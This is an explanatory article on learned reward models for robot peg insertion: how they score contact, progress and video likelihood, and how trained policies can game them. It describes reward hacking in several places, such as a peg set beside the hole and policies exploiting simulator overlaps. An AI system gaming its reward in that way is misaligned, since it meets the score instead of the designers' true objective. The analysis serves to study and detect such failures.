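# Learned robot rewards: whether they recognise bad physical interactions, and why their progress scores can be gamed

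## What a learned reward is and what counts as a bad physical interaction

A robot arm can learn to insert a peg into a hole by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The robot makes an attempt, a program scores what happened with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The rule by which the robot chooses its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. One attempt from start to end is an episode, for which many papers say rollout or execution. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

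r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers can write a robot's reward by hand, as a formula, or train a second model to score the robot's behaviour. This second model, called a learned reward, is trained on videos, human judgements or demonstrations (recorded episodes, usually successful ones). Learned rewards are appealing partly because they save labour. *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020) explains that touch makes a hand-written formula especially hard to get right because the dynamics are discontinuous, with forces that jump the moment two parts meet, and the sensor readings have many dimensions.

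Engineers can write a reward as a formula or train a model to produce it. Either way, the reward stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want the robot to achieve, including how it should treat objects on the way. Both kinds of reward can depart from that objective.

### Four episodes with one peg

Peg insertion is a useful test case because success is easy to define but hard to see. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies insertion with gaps between peg and hole as small as 0.02 mm. The robot first searches for the opening and then pushes the peg down, and either phase can go wrong.

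The examples in this section are four episodes of a robot peg-insertion task. In the clean insertion, the peg goes straight into the hole. In the corrected insertion, the peg lands on the rim of the hole, and the robot shifts it sideways until it drops in. In the table strike, the peg misses the block that contains the hole and hits the table hard. In the last episode, the robot sets the peg down beside the block, at about the right height, and the peg looks inserted from the camera's angle.

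The corrected insertion counts as a full success, because at tight clearances the robot finds the hole by touching the rim. Ma and colleagues gave a real robot a hole position that was wrong by up to 3 mm and compared two policies. The policy with fingertip force readings succeeded in 38 of 45 trials, and the one without them succeeded in 31. Peak contact force averaged 2.65 newtons with the readings and 3.08 without. The better policy still made contact, but it touched more lightly and used the force readings to adjust, so a reward that punished every touch would punish this skill.

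Nor is the peg beside the hole an invented case. Ma and colleagues saw it in simulation, under a hand-written reward that measured the distance between four points along the peg and the places where those points should end up. When the peg stands upright, that distance is

d = √(d_xy² + d_z²)

with d_xy the sideways error and d_z the error in height. Put in some made-up figures. A peg directly above the hole but 30 mm too high has a distance of 30 mm. A peg at the right height but 20 mm to the side, resting next to the block, has a distance of 20 mm and scores better, although it can never go in from there. Policies that could not enter the tight hole did place the peg beside it, and when training aimed straight at the bottom of the hole the success rate stayed near zero. The replacement reward multiplied the payment for depth by exp(−κ·d_xy). With the value of κ that they list for a hexagonal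 peg, a peg 20 mm to the side earns about 14% of the full payment for depth. Success rose to 98.2%.

Behaviour that earns reward without meeting the true objective is usually called gaming or reward hacking. It can also occur when the reward is not learned.

### Three things that "implausible" can mean

Calling the table strike "implausible" would be ambiguous because the word covers three different things, and a method that detects one of them may miss the others.

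The table strike is contact that is physically possible but unwanted. No physical fact settles whether a touch is bad; that depends on the designers' preferences, which differ. *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) counts contact as a collision only when the force exceeds a set limit, so a light touch on the rim goes unpunished. The reward in *Sim2Real for Peg-Hole Insertion with Eye-in-Hand Camera* (2020) has a negative term for every collision with the part that holds the hole, so the corrected insertion would be penalised too. By contrast, *Making Sense of Vision and Touch* (2019) lists "touched the box" as a grade of partial completion, below "inserted into hole".

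A motion can also be implausible in a statistical sense, meaning that it does not resemble the demonstrations. Some learned rewards use a video model to score how likely the robot's motion is. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes such a score as measuring how ordinary a trajectory looks. The score can easily fail to track correctness. If every demonstration is a clean insertion, an insertion that succeeds after a correction looks odd, while a failed attempt that leaves the peg beside the hole has most of the same motion as a clean insertion and a nearly identical final image.

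Finally, an event can break physical law, as when a solid peg passes through the solid wall of the hole. This happens only in simulators, which compute contact approximately, and in video from generative models. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, call small overlaps between simulated parts unavoidable and warn that a policy can exploit them for reward. They therefore sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg, measure how deep any of them lies inside the other part, discard episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap and give the rest less weight the deeper the overlap. Policies trained with this procedure succeeded in roughly 85 to 88% of simulated trials, whereas no variant without the full procedure got above 40%. In *Midas* (2022), which had no such check, the peg visibly cut into its container in many of the runs counted as successful in the simulator Bullet. Generated video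 has a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues report that one judging model's accuracy differed by eight points between generated and recorded video of the same tasks, which the developers attributed to artifacts in the generated video.

The table below compares one detector for each sense of the word on the four episodes and on a simulated peg that passes through the wall. The entries follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

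| Episode | Limit on contact force | Likeness to clean demonstrations | Check for overlapping solids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean insertion | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Corrected insertion | no alarm if the touch is light | possible false alarm | no alarm |
| Table strike | alarm | probable alarm | no alarm |
| Peg beside the hole | no alarm if set down gently | possibly no alarm | no alarm |
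| Peg through the wall (simulation only) | possibly no alarm | possibly no alarm | alarm |

The row for the peg beside the hole is troubling because it can pass all three. Nothing implausible in any sense has happened, but the outcome is wrong, and only a reward that tracks the outcome will detect that.

### What the reward receives as input

A hand-written reward can deal with most of these cases because its authors choose what it measures. The formula of Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues has two parts. One pays more the closer the contact force is to the force wanted for insertion. The other, before weighting, pays

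- 100 + 100·(1 − t/T) if the robot completes the task at step t of the T steps allowed,
- −50 for a collision, which also ends the episode,
- 0 otherwise.

The task counts as complete when the robot's hand is within 1 mm of the true goal position. If the clean insertion takes 40% of the allowed time and the corrected insertion takes 70%, this part of the reward is 160 for the first and 130 for the second. The table strike gets −50 and can no longer receive the completion bonus, and the peg beside the hole gets nothing. This ranks all four episodes sensibly, but it depends on a force sensor at the robot's wrist and on knowing exactly where the hole is during training.

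A simulator supplies the position of every object, so no camera has to find them. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, uses the positions of the gripper, the object and the target to compute rewards on a scale from 0 to 10. For peg insertion, it adds negative components that steer the policy away from collisions with the box. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that these quantities are often noisy or missing outside the laboratory.

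The typical learned reward works from much less information. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and often outputs a progress score from 0 to 1 for how far the task has advanced. Many of these models use sparse frames or short clips, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they may miss precise alignment, slight movements of an object, an unstable grasp or the early signs of a failed contact. The table strike, for example, may last a fraction of a second and fall between two frames. Even if a frame captures it, a rigid peg under 3 newtons of load looks much the same as one under 30. *Learning Dense Reward with Temporal Variant Self-Supervision* (2022) likewise describes behaviour in contact-rich tasks as hard to observe from vision alone.

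This limit comes from the inputs and labels, however, not from learning itself. *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* trains its reward on several kinds of sensor data and tests it on peg-in-hole and USB insertion. Human annotators can also mark whether a contact was acceptable or a grasp stable, although Zhang and colleagues note that such dense labelling is costly and subjective. A learned reward can register the table strike only if its input differs when the strike occurs and its training tied that difference to a lower score.

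### Counting the errors

A failed episode that the reward scores as a success is a false positive. To count them one needs a threshold. Take twenty episodes and call any score above 0.5 a success:

| Episodes | Number | True outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean insertions | 7 | success | 0.90 |
| Corrected insertions | 3 | success | 0.70 |
| Table strikes | 9 | failure | 0.20 |
| Peg beside the hole | 1 | failure | 0.95 |

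One of the ten failures is above the threshold, so the false positive rate is 10%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, written AUC in some papers) is a common summary that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. Every success scores above the nine table strikes but below the peg beside the hole, so 90 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.90.

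Adding ninety episodes in which the arm never gets near the block, each with a score of 0.05, brings the total to 1,000 pairs. Of these, 990 are in the right order, so the AUROC is now 0.99. This is because the set contains more easy failures, not because the reward has changed.

*CaPtain* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a robot's episode will succeed. Its AUROC is 0.970 over a set of 15,000 episodes, but 0.904 among episodes that share a starting state. Some starting states are presumably easier than others, so a model can raise its overall AUROC just by telling easy starts from hard ones. To train a policy, the model has to make the harder comparison between two things the policy might do from the same state.

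The number of false positives also depends on what the true objective includes. If the robot strikes the table and then inserts the peg properly, a check of the final state passes the episode. That pass is a false positive if the designers also want the robot to avoid hitting the table. Wan and colleagues find that, across the benchmarks that score safety separately from task success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

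### Scoring a fixed set and serving as the target of training

Both numbers measure how well a reward scores existing episodes, which is what matters for some uses. An engineer who sorts the original twenty episodes by score and keeps those above 0.5 gets ten good insertions and one bad episode, which is only a nuisance. Wan and colleagues count choosing training data and ranking finished policies among these uses, because whatever produced the episodes had no access to the score and the errors average out.

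In training, by contrast, the policy generates new episodes, the reward scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In the example, the peg beside the hole gets the highest score, 0.95. If the policy can reach that outcome reliably, training favours it over a clean insertion, which scores 0.90, and a mistake that occurred in one episode in twenty can become the robot's usual behaviour. The reward therefore has to meet a much stricter standard than good average accuracy, because a single rare kind of failure with a high score can ruin the trained policy if it comes up during training.

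Rising task success during training is not a sufficient safeguard either. The two usual checks are whether the reward separates successes from failures and whether the success rate goes up. *CriticHack* (2026) reports policies that did well on both while the robot was also learning to act on the wrong object.

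## Progress measures learned from demonstrations

In a video of a successful peg insertion, the peg starts in the air and ends in the hole, so a later frame usually shows more of the task done than an earlier one. Many learned rewards turn the order of the frames into a progress score. Nobody has to annotate the videos, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the method assumes progress is closely linked to time.

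### From frame order to a score

Training starts from a set of successful demonstrations. A program labels every frame by its position, so that in a demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label

y = (t − 1)/(T − 1)

The first frame is labelled 0 and the last is labelled 1. In a clean insertion that takes 101 frames, the peg is hovering over the hole at frame 51, which is labelled 0.50, and is halfway in at frame 81, which is labelled 0.80.

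A neural network f then learns to predict the label from the image alone. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error over all demonstration frames:

L = average of (f(image) − y)²

After training, the network scores frames from new episodes. It receives the image without a frame number, so a peg hovering over the hole should score about 0.5 whether the robot took two seconds to get there or twenty. The reward can be this score or its change from one step to the next, and each has its own loopholes.

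Position labels imply that a task advances at constant speed, which it rarely does. Zhang and colleagues give the example of careful alignment, which may produce a long plateau, while completing a major step may produce a jump. *Rank2Reward* (2024) uses only the order. It takes two frames from the same expert video and treats the later one as preferred, as if a person had compared them. A common model of such preferences gives each frame a score u and sets

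P(frame B is later than frame A) = 1/(1 + e^−(u_B − u_A))

For example, a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Training raises the probability for pairs in the correct order, but no frame has to reach a particular value.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also trains on pairs of frames, but its labels keep the distance in time. The label for going from frame u to frame v is (v − u)/(T − 1). In the clean insertion, the pair from frame 51 to frame 81 has the label 0.30, and the reversed pair has −0.30. The method samples a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. Training favours neighbouring frames this way because the reward later compares each frame of an episode with the next.

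Rewards of this kind can train good policies. With 100 demonstration videos per task, Liu and colleagues' method had the highest final success rate on nine of ten Meta-World tasks, and it outperformed the benchmark's own hand-written reward on nine. In these runs, however, the simulator also gave the policy a bonus for true success, which an outcome like the peg beside the hole would not have earned.

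A score that depends on a single frame can't distinguish between stages of a task that look the same. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that reaches for a drawer, puts an object in and withdraws its hand. The same image occurs four steps before the end and again one step before it, so the network learns to predict the average, about 2.5 steps. They suggest giving the network a window of past frames. The corrected insertion has the same problem on a small scale, because the peg may cross the same part of the rim more than once.

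### Why a table strike may lower the score

The loss L is an average over frames of successful demonstrations, and none of those frames shows a peg hitting the table. Two networks that agree on every demonstration frame therefore have the same loss, even if one gives the table strike a score of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. The basic training does not favour the network with the lower score, and the score a strike gets depends on how the network generalises to images outside the training set.

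The score may still fall after an impact, and the easiest reason to understand is lost progress. If the impact throws the arm upwards or twists the peg in the gripper, the next images resemble early frames, which have low labels. The score then reflects where the peg ended up, with no separate penalty for the impact. If a hard strike leaves the peg in place and the robot carries on, the score curve may not show the strike at all. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which compares several video-language models as progress scorers, lists missed brief events among their recurring errors.

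An unfamiliar image may also lower the score, but less dependably. The network returns a score even for an image unlike any in its training set, and that score can be high. For example, a tilted peg close to the block might score high because it looks most like the frame just before insertion.

Liu and colleagues plotted scores from four methods on one successful and one failed attempt at each of two simulated tasks. In the failed attempt at opening a window, the robot made the opening motion in mid-air and never touched the handle. Rank2Reward and VIP, a method that estimates the distance to a goal image, gave misleading scores because of visual similarity. PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame falls between a start image and a goal image, gave scores that spiked early. Only TimeRewarder's score stayed low until the robot made meaningful contact. All four methods learn progress from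 successful videos, yet they disagreed about the same failure, which is consistent with such videos not determining how a failure should be scored. Two failed attempts, which the developers of one of the methods picked as representative, are too few to rank the methods.

The reversed pairs in TimeRewarder supply some negative examples without any recorded failures. When Liu and colleagues trained on forward pairs only, success dropped sharply on two tasks in which failed grasps are common. They attribute this to the network scoring a failed grasp as partial success. Reversal helps with failures that look like a demonstration played backwards, such as a peg coming out of the hole. It provides no examples of the robot striking the table, because that doesn't appear in any demonstration, whether played forwards or backwards.

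The loss can also include the robot's own attempts. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes an earlier method that gives expert frames values that rise towards the goal and pushes the values of all frames from the policy's episodes towards zero. This loss lowers the score of a table strike if the policy has produced one. It also lowers the scores of the policy's other attempts, including good ones, and the paper criticises the method for discouraging exploration.

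### DREM and the failed search

*Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* applied the idea to peg insertion in 2020 and added touch as an input. Its method, DREM (Dense Rewards for Multimodal Observations), uses one image each from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, plus the last eight readings from a six-axis force-torque sensor on the robot's wrist. The simulated experiments used a round peg with a clearance of 2.4 mm, a far looser fit than in InsertAnything.

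DREM needs only one demonstration, because it generates its training data by working backwards from success:

1. Start with the peg in the hole and call this depth 0.
2. Try 500 random actions from there and record the sensor readings after each one as depth 1.
3. Keep the result in which the robot's hand is closest to its place at the corresponding moment of the demonstration.
4. Repeat from that state with depth 2, depth 3 and so on, until the hand is above a set height.

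The depth counts steps from the goal and replaces the frame number. Working backwards is efficient because a peg has fewer possible positions in the hole than at the start of an episode. But all 500 results at one depth get the same label, whether the random action jammed the peg against the wall of the hole or lifted it gently, so the labels don't penalise bad contact.

A neural network converts the sensor readings into a vector of 128 numbers. The distance D between two states is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the reward for a state s is

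R(s) = 1 − D(s, goal)/D(start, goal)

The reward is 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. If the distance to the goal has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Training uses pairs of states. When two states are more than four steps apart, the loss penalises the network if the later one is not closer to the goal by at least 0.04 per step, or 0.4 for a gap of ten steps. For pairs up to four steps apart, the difference should lie between 0 and 0.04. Another loss term penalises errors in reconstructing the sensor readings from the vector, which helps keep the force information in it.

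The researchers then scripted four ways of handling the peg and plotted the learned reward for each.

| Scripted policy | What the robot does | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct success | Inserts the peg straight into the hole | Rises roughly in a line from 0 to 1 |
| Align, then insert | Touches the surface slightly off centre, aligns the peg and inserts it | Rises until contact, stays roughly level during alignment, then rises to 1 |
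| Failed search | Touches the surface slightly off centre, moves further from the hole while still touching, then loses contact | Rises, levels off, then drops abruptly below 0.1 |
| Random | Moves at random | Fluctuates close to 0 |

The failed search is the nearest of the four to a table strike. The reward fell at the step when the peg lost contact with the surface around the hole and the vertical force went from a large positive value to about zero, not when the peg first touched the surface. While the peg was sliding away from the hole, the reward levelled off much as it did during the successful alignment. The curve therefore shows a response to the end of contact, but no sign that the reward distinguished a search in the wrong direction from one in the right direction while the peg was still touching the surface.

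A reward that does not fall at first touch suits the corrected insertion, but there is little reason to expect it to fall when a peg hits the table. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is based on concepts such as being in contact and losing contact. If so, the sudden upward force of a table strike might even resemble reaching the hole, and the score might stay high until the peg bounced off. This is a guess, because none of the four scripts includes a table strike.

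Policies trained with DREM learned faster and succeeded more often than policies trained with an image-only version of the same reward. The improvement could come from the force readings in the reward, from those given to the policies, or from both, because the DREM policies also received force readings while the policies in all the other runs worked from images. The image-only version is better evidence for the use of time order, because it beat both a hand-written distance reward and a reward for final success alone, on the peg and on a tighter USB connector.

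### Subtask labels and REDS

Frame position puts a whole task on one scale, although grasping a peg and inserting it are quite different activities. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into subtasks. Its method, REDS (Reward learning from Demonstration with Segmentations), labels each demonstration frame with the current subtask's number and treats this number as the ground-truth reward. Meta-World's peg task has four subtasks: grabbing the peg, lifting it, inserting it into the side of a box and holding it there.

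The labels for this task come from the benchmark's code, which counts the peg as inserted when it is within 0.07 simulator length units of the target. The conditions for the labels check positions and whether the gripper is open, but not force or collisions. A demonstration in which the peg banged into the box on its way to the hole could therefore have the same sequence of labels as a clean one.

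To fit the learned reward to these labels, Kim and colleagues minimise the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), an existing measure of how far apart two rewards are. Its purpose is to ignore differences that leave the best policy unchanged, such as a change of scale. For rewards that depend only on the state, the computation subtracts from each reward its average over a sample of states,

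C(R)(s) = R(s) − average of R

and then compares the results for two rewards A and B:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between C(A) and C(B) over the sampled states. The distance is 0 for two rewards that rise and fall in exact proportion, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.707 for rewards with no correlation.

The subtask number stays constant within a subtask, so fitting it closely would produce a staircase that gives the policy little guidance between steps. A progress term therefore brings time order back in. For two frames from an expert demonstration, it adds the penalty

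max(0, ε − (R(later frame) − R(earlier frame)))

with ε set to 0.05. If the later frame scores only 0.02 higher, the penalty is 0.03, and a lead of 0.05 or more costs nothing.

During a new episode, the model has to infer the current subtask. It compares the last four frames with a written description of each subtask, such as "a robot arm lifting the green peg from the floor", and picks the closest match. To avoid crediting a step too early, Kim and colleagues add a small bonus for earlier subtasks. For the peg task, the bonus is 0.03 for grabbing, 0.02 for lifting, 0.01 for inserting and zero for holding. The model then computes the reward for the subtask it has picked. None of the descriptions covers striking the table, so the model has to match a frame of a table strike to one of the four ordinary subtasks.

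Kim and colleagues measured how closely several learned rewards agreed with Meta-World's hand-written reward on new episodes from a policy trained on expert demonstrations. They compared REDS with their own version of Rank2Reward, with VIPER, which scores the robot's motion by how likely it is under a video-prediction model, and with ORIL, which trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from other behaviour. The last column below is 1 − 2 × (distance)², which follows from the formula, and is approximate if the published distance is an average over batches.

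| Reward | EPIC distance for peg insertion | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| REDS | 0.467 | 0.56 |
| *Rank2Reward* | 0.581 | 0.33 |
| VIPER | 0.597 | 0.29 |
| ORIL | 0.699 | 0.02 |

REDS is clearly the closest to the hand-written reward, though its correlation of 0.56 is only moderate, and ORIL has almost no correlation. When the rewards are compared with the subtask labels instead, the distance for REDS is 0.438, and the others range from 0.602 to 0.700. The ranking held to some extent when the rewards were used to train policies. Policies trained with REDS achieved some success on all eight Meta-World tasks that Kim and colleagues tried, while the other learned rewards did much worse on complex tasks such as peg insertion.

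An EPIC distance averages over many states, so it can be low even when a learned reward misses a brief bad interaction. In a made-up episode of 100 frames, a reference reward climbs evenly from 0 to 1, except that it drops to 0 for the 61st and 62nd frames, when the peg strikes the table. A learned reward that matches the other 98 frames but keeps climbing through the strike has a correlation of about 0.96 with the reference and an EPIC distance of about 0.14, which is far better than any figure listed in the table.

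The same gap appears on a real robot. In a furniture task where the robot attaches a leg to a tabletop, the distance between REDS and the subtask labels was 0.071, a correlation of about 0.99. Yet Kim and colleagues report that REDS struggles to distinguish subtle changes such as the screwing of the leg. After 150 practice episodes, the average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45 with REDS and from 1.10 to 1.25 with VIPER. Inserting the leg is the fourth subtask, so the average attempt ended before it, and the improvement is weak evidence about how the reward handles contact during insertion.

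### Example curves and detection rates

The table strike in the running example is hypothetical. No one appears to have published a case of a learned reward falling when a peg hits a table, so no false positive rate is available for such a reward.

The nearest published case is *DenseReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on deliberately produced failures of a pick-and-place robot. To produce a collision, the researchers switch off collision avoidance in the motion planner and force the arm along a path that hits an object or the table. The labels for these episodes rise until the collision and decay afterwards. In a plotted example, the trained model's score drops during a collision and climbs again once the arm has cleared the obstruction. This is the desired response to a table strike, but the model learned it from labels that specify a drop in score, so the result does not show that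 learning from the time order of successful demonstrations would produce the same drop.

A plotted example also doesn't show how often the score falls. A reward that responded to only one strike in five would still produce some convincing plots, and researchers choose which plots to print. Measuring a detection rate requires a rule for when a curve counts as an alarm and a set of episodes that includes harmless contacts. *Robometer* (2026) has such a rule, which flags a failure when predicted progress falls or stagnates. Its examples include sharp declines after the robot drops an object. Suppose a similar rule raises an alarm in 40 of 50 table strikes and 10 of 50 corrected insertions. It detects 80% of the strikes and raises false alarms in 20% of the insertions. The ten missed strikes can become false positives if their episodes also end with high scores.

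The usual test of a progress measure leaves out such failures. Liu and colleagues, for instance, check whether the score rises steadily with time on unseen expert videos. A perfectly steady rise gets +1, even if the score tracks only elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests on successful, steadily advancing demonstrations cannot distinguish real progress from elapsed time, and they call for tests that include failures, reversals, plateaus and recoveries.

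Kim and colleagues measured how precisely REDS identifies the current subtask, including in imperfect episodes. Before any retraining on failures, its precision was 94.5% on 50 unseen expert demonstrations and 70.9% on 50 episodes from policies still in training. Retraining raised the second figure to 91.5%. These figures do not measure whether REDS recognises bad physical interactions. If a peg strikes the table during an attempted insertion, "inserting" still counts as the correct answer.

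## Rewards that score how predictable or plausible a motion is

A learned reward can also come from a model that predicts video. The model trains on videos of successful peg insertions to predict each frame from the ones before it, so nobody has to record or label failures. When the peg is just above the hole, the model gives a high probability to a next frame with the peg slightly lower. If the peg hits the table and bounces instead, the model gives the next frame a very low probability, so the reward falls.

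### Likelihood and entropy

The approach goes back to two methods. VIPER, which Escontrela and colleagues introduced in 2023, rewards the robot with the logarithm of the probability that the video model gave to the next frame:

r = ln p(next frame | frames so far)

A frame that the model predicted with certainty earns 0, and less likely frames earn increasingly negative rewards. Diffusion Reward, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a related quantity. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, describe it as the negative conditional entropy of a video model that receives the recent frames. If the model could choose among a short list of possible next frames, the entropy would be

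H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the list and p is the probability of each frame. The reward is −H, so it is highest when the model is confident about what comes next. Suppose the peg is over the hole and the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The reward is −0.33. After a bounce, four continuations might be equally likely, and the reward drops to −1.39.

VIPER and Diffusion Reward respond to a collision at different moments. VIPER compares the frame of the impact with a prediction from before the impact. Diffusion Reward's score depends on the entropy of the model's predictions, which are based only on frames it already has. A collision can therefore lower the score only afterwards, and only if the predictions then become more varied. The score can also fall when nothing is wrong, for example when the robot has several equally good ways to continue.

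### Ordinary is not the same as correct

The table below applies the likelihood reward to five episodes of ten steps each. The probabilities are made up.

| Episode | Probability of each new frame | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless arm | 0.9 for all ten | −1.1 |
| Clean insertion | 0.5 for all ten | −6.9 |
| Peg beside the hole | 0.5 for nine, 0.3 for one | −7.4 |
| Table strike | 0.5 for nine, 0.001 for one | −13.1 |
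| Corrected insertion | 0.5 for six, 0.02 for four | −19.8 |

The table strike scores well below the clean insertion, as intended. But the corrected insertion scores even lower, because its four fairly unusual frames lower the score more than the strike's one extremely unusual frame. The peg beside the hole is barely penalised, and the motionless arm, which achieves nothing, scores highest.

A real video model might favour a motionless arm, because after several identical frames another identical frame is easy to predict, particularly if the demonstrations contain pauses. A model trained on demonstrations without pauses might instead predict that the arm will start moving, and would then give stillness a lower score. VIPER also has an optional term that encourages exploration, which could help the robot leave such motionless states.

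A predictable motion can still be useless or wrong. Wan and colleagues group VIPER with other scores taken from signals that a model already computes. They find these scores the easiest to obtain, but the signals describe the model itself and relate only indirectly to task performance.

Kim and colleagues used VIPER as a baseline for REDS, and their measurements fit this account. On four Meta-World tasks, the distance between VIPER's reward and the benchmark's hand-written reward implies a correlation of 0.22 to 0.30. On the real furniture task of attaching a table leg, the distance between VIPER's reward and the subtask labels was 0.7035, which implies a correlation of about 0.01. A likely frame gets the same reward whether the robot is reaching for the leg or screwing it in, so the formula doesn't make the reward rise as the robot completes subtasks. Kim and colleagues set VIPER's exploration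 term to zero for this task, so the result reflects likelihood alone.

They also observe that earlier learned rewards, which use a few consecutive frames or a final goal image, often give too much weight to picking up the leg and too little to inserting and tightening it. This is a serious fault when training a policy, because contact matters most during insertion and tightening.

### Comparing the motion with a predicted success

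Dream2Reward keeps the predictive model but uses its output differently. Instead of asking how probable the new frame was, it asks whether the scene changed in the way it would have changed in a successful episode. The calculation has four steps:

1. A fixed image encoder turns each camera frame into a long vector of numbers.
2. From four past frames and the written instruction, a model trained on successful episodes predicts the vector half a second later.
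3. Subtracting the starting vector from the prediction gives the expected change, v. Subtracting it from the vector of the real later frame gives the observed change, u.
4. The reward compares u with v in direction and in size.

Direction is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, a, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. With the setting that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues use, agreement in size reduces to

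m = the smaller of |u|/|v| and |v|/|u|

so a change half as large as expected and one twice as large both get 0.5. The reward is

r = a·m − 0.3·(1 − m)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying a by m means that a motion in the right direction cannot earn full reward if its size is wrong, and the second term adds a further penalty for a mismatch in size. Here are some made-up cases:

| What happens in half a second | a | \|u\|/\|v\| | Reward |
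|---|---|---|---|
| Peg goes down as predicted | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Peg goes down twice as fast as predicted | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Peg slides sideways to find the hole | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Arm barely moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Peg bounces off the table | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.40 |

This fixes the worst fault of the likelihood reward, because a stalled arm now gets a negative score whenever the model predicts movement. But the reward still compares the robot's motion with how successful demonstrations usually go. A policy that inserts the peg correctly at twice the demonstrators' speed earns a third as much per step, and searching for the hole earns little unless the model predicts a sideways correction from that position. The model may predict one, because each prediction starts from the real current scene. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues plot one example in which the robot misses a grasp and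 the reward rises again as it recovers.

The formula alone does not determine the score when the peg is beside the hole. If the model predicts that the peg will move sideways to the opening, lowering it beside the block scores poorly. If the model predicts further descent, the wrong motion matches the prediction and scores well.

The method's guarantee is also weakest for tight insertion. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues prove that if the predicted change is off by ε, the reward is off by at most 3.3·ε/s, where s is a lower limit on the size of the predicted change. When a robot aligns a peg to within a fraction of a millimetre, the image hardly changes, so s is small and even a slight prediction error might alter the score considerably. The frames are also a quarter of a second apart, so the model can miss a brief strike.

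### The test on 400 real-robot episodes

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the reward on four real-robot tasks: putting a cucumber on a plate, opening a bag and inserting a package, placing vegetables with a pressure cooker, and removing a divider to take out food. Each task had 50 human demonstrations and 50 episodes from a trained policy. Of the 400 episodes, 234 succeeded and 166 failed. The reward model's training data contained no failures.

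The researchers averaged the reward over each episode and measured how often a successful episode scored higher than a failed one. They compared Dream2Reward with Robometer, which combines progress scores with comparisons of whole episodes, and with Robo-Dopamine, which scores step-by-step progress. They also tested a version of Dream2Reward that kept the trained model but replaced the comparison of changes with denoising energy, a measure of how well a generative model fits its input.

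| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dream2Reward | 0.95 |
| Robometer | 0.93 |
| Dream2Reward, direction only | 0.92 |
| Dream2Reward, size only | 0.92 |
| Dream2Reward without the written instruction | 0.80 |
| Denoising energy from the same model | 0.458 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.41 |

The denoising energy result is the most direct evidence that a motion can fit a predictive model without doing the task correctly. Its AUROC was 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and the average within single tasks was only 0.273, meaning a failure usually outscored a success. This is possibly because stalled robots are easy to predict, but the experiment doesn't test that. The comparison didn't include VIPER or Diffusion Reward, whose likelihood and entropy scores are not identical to denoising energy.

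The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because of where the successes came from. All 200 human demonstrations succeeded, while only 34 of the 200 policy episodes did, and every failure came from the policy. Consider a score that recognises human demonstrations perfectly and otherwise guesses. It ranks 200 × 166 pairs correctly and, on average, half of the remaining 34 × 166, which gives

AUROC = (33,200 + 2,822)/38,844 ≈ 0.93

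This equals Robometer's result and is close to Dream2Reward's, even though the score uses no information about failure. If Dream2Reward ranked every demonstration above every failure, its AUROC among the policy's own episodes could be as low as about 0.66 and still produce the overall figure. The true value may be much higher, but these results don't measure how well the reward separates good from bad attempts by the same policy, which is the comparison that matters for training.

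Tests on a separate set of episodes from 40 tasks, which people had rated for quality, give Dream2Reward some support. It scored 74.5% of the steps in low-rated episodes below a neutral level, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues compared below-median steps from successful and failed episodes, the AUROC on the weakest task was 0.661 for Dream2Reward and 0.580 for Robometer. Dream2Reward separates the episodes better than the alternatives do, but the difference is small on some tasks.

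Training results also favour Dream2Reward. In simulation, policies trained on it learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while policies trained on Robo-Dopamine solved neither task. On the microwave task, the top 20% of checkpoints by learned reward had a true success rate of 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 100% with Dream2Reward.

On the real robot, the researchers used each reward to label a fixed set of recorded episodes, then trained a model on those labels to guide the existing policy. Over 200 trials, the policy succeeded 34.5% of the time with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 17% without guidance. The gain over no guidance is clear, but the 6.5-point lead over Robometer could be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from −3 to 16 points.

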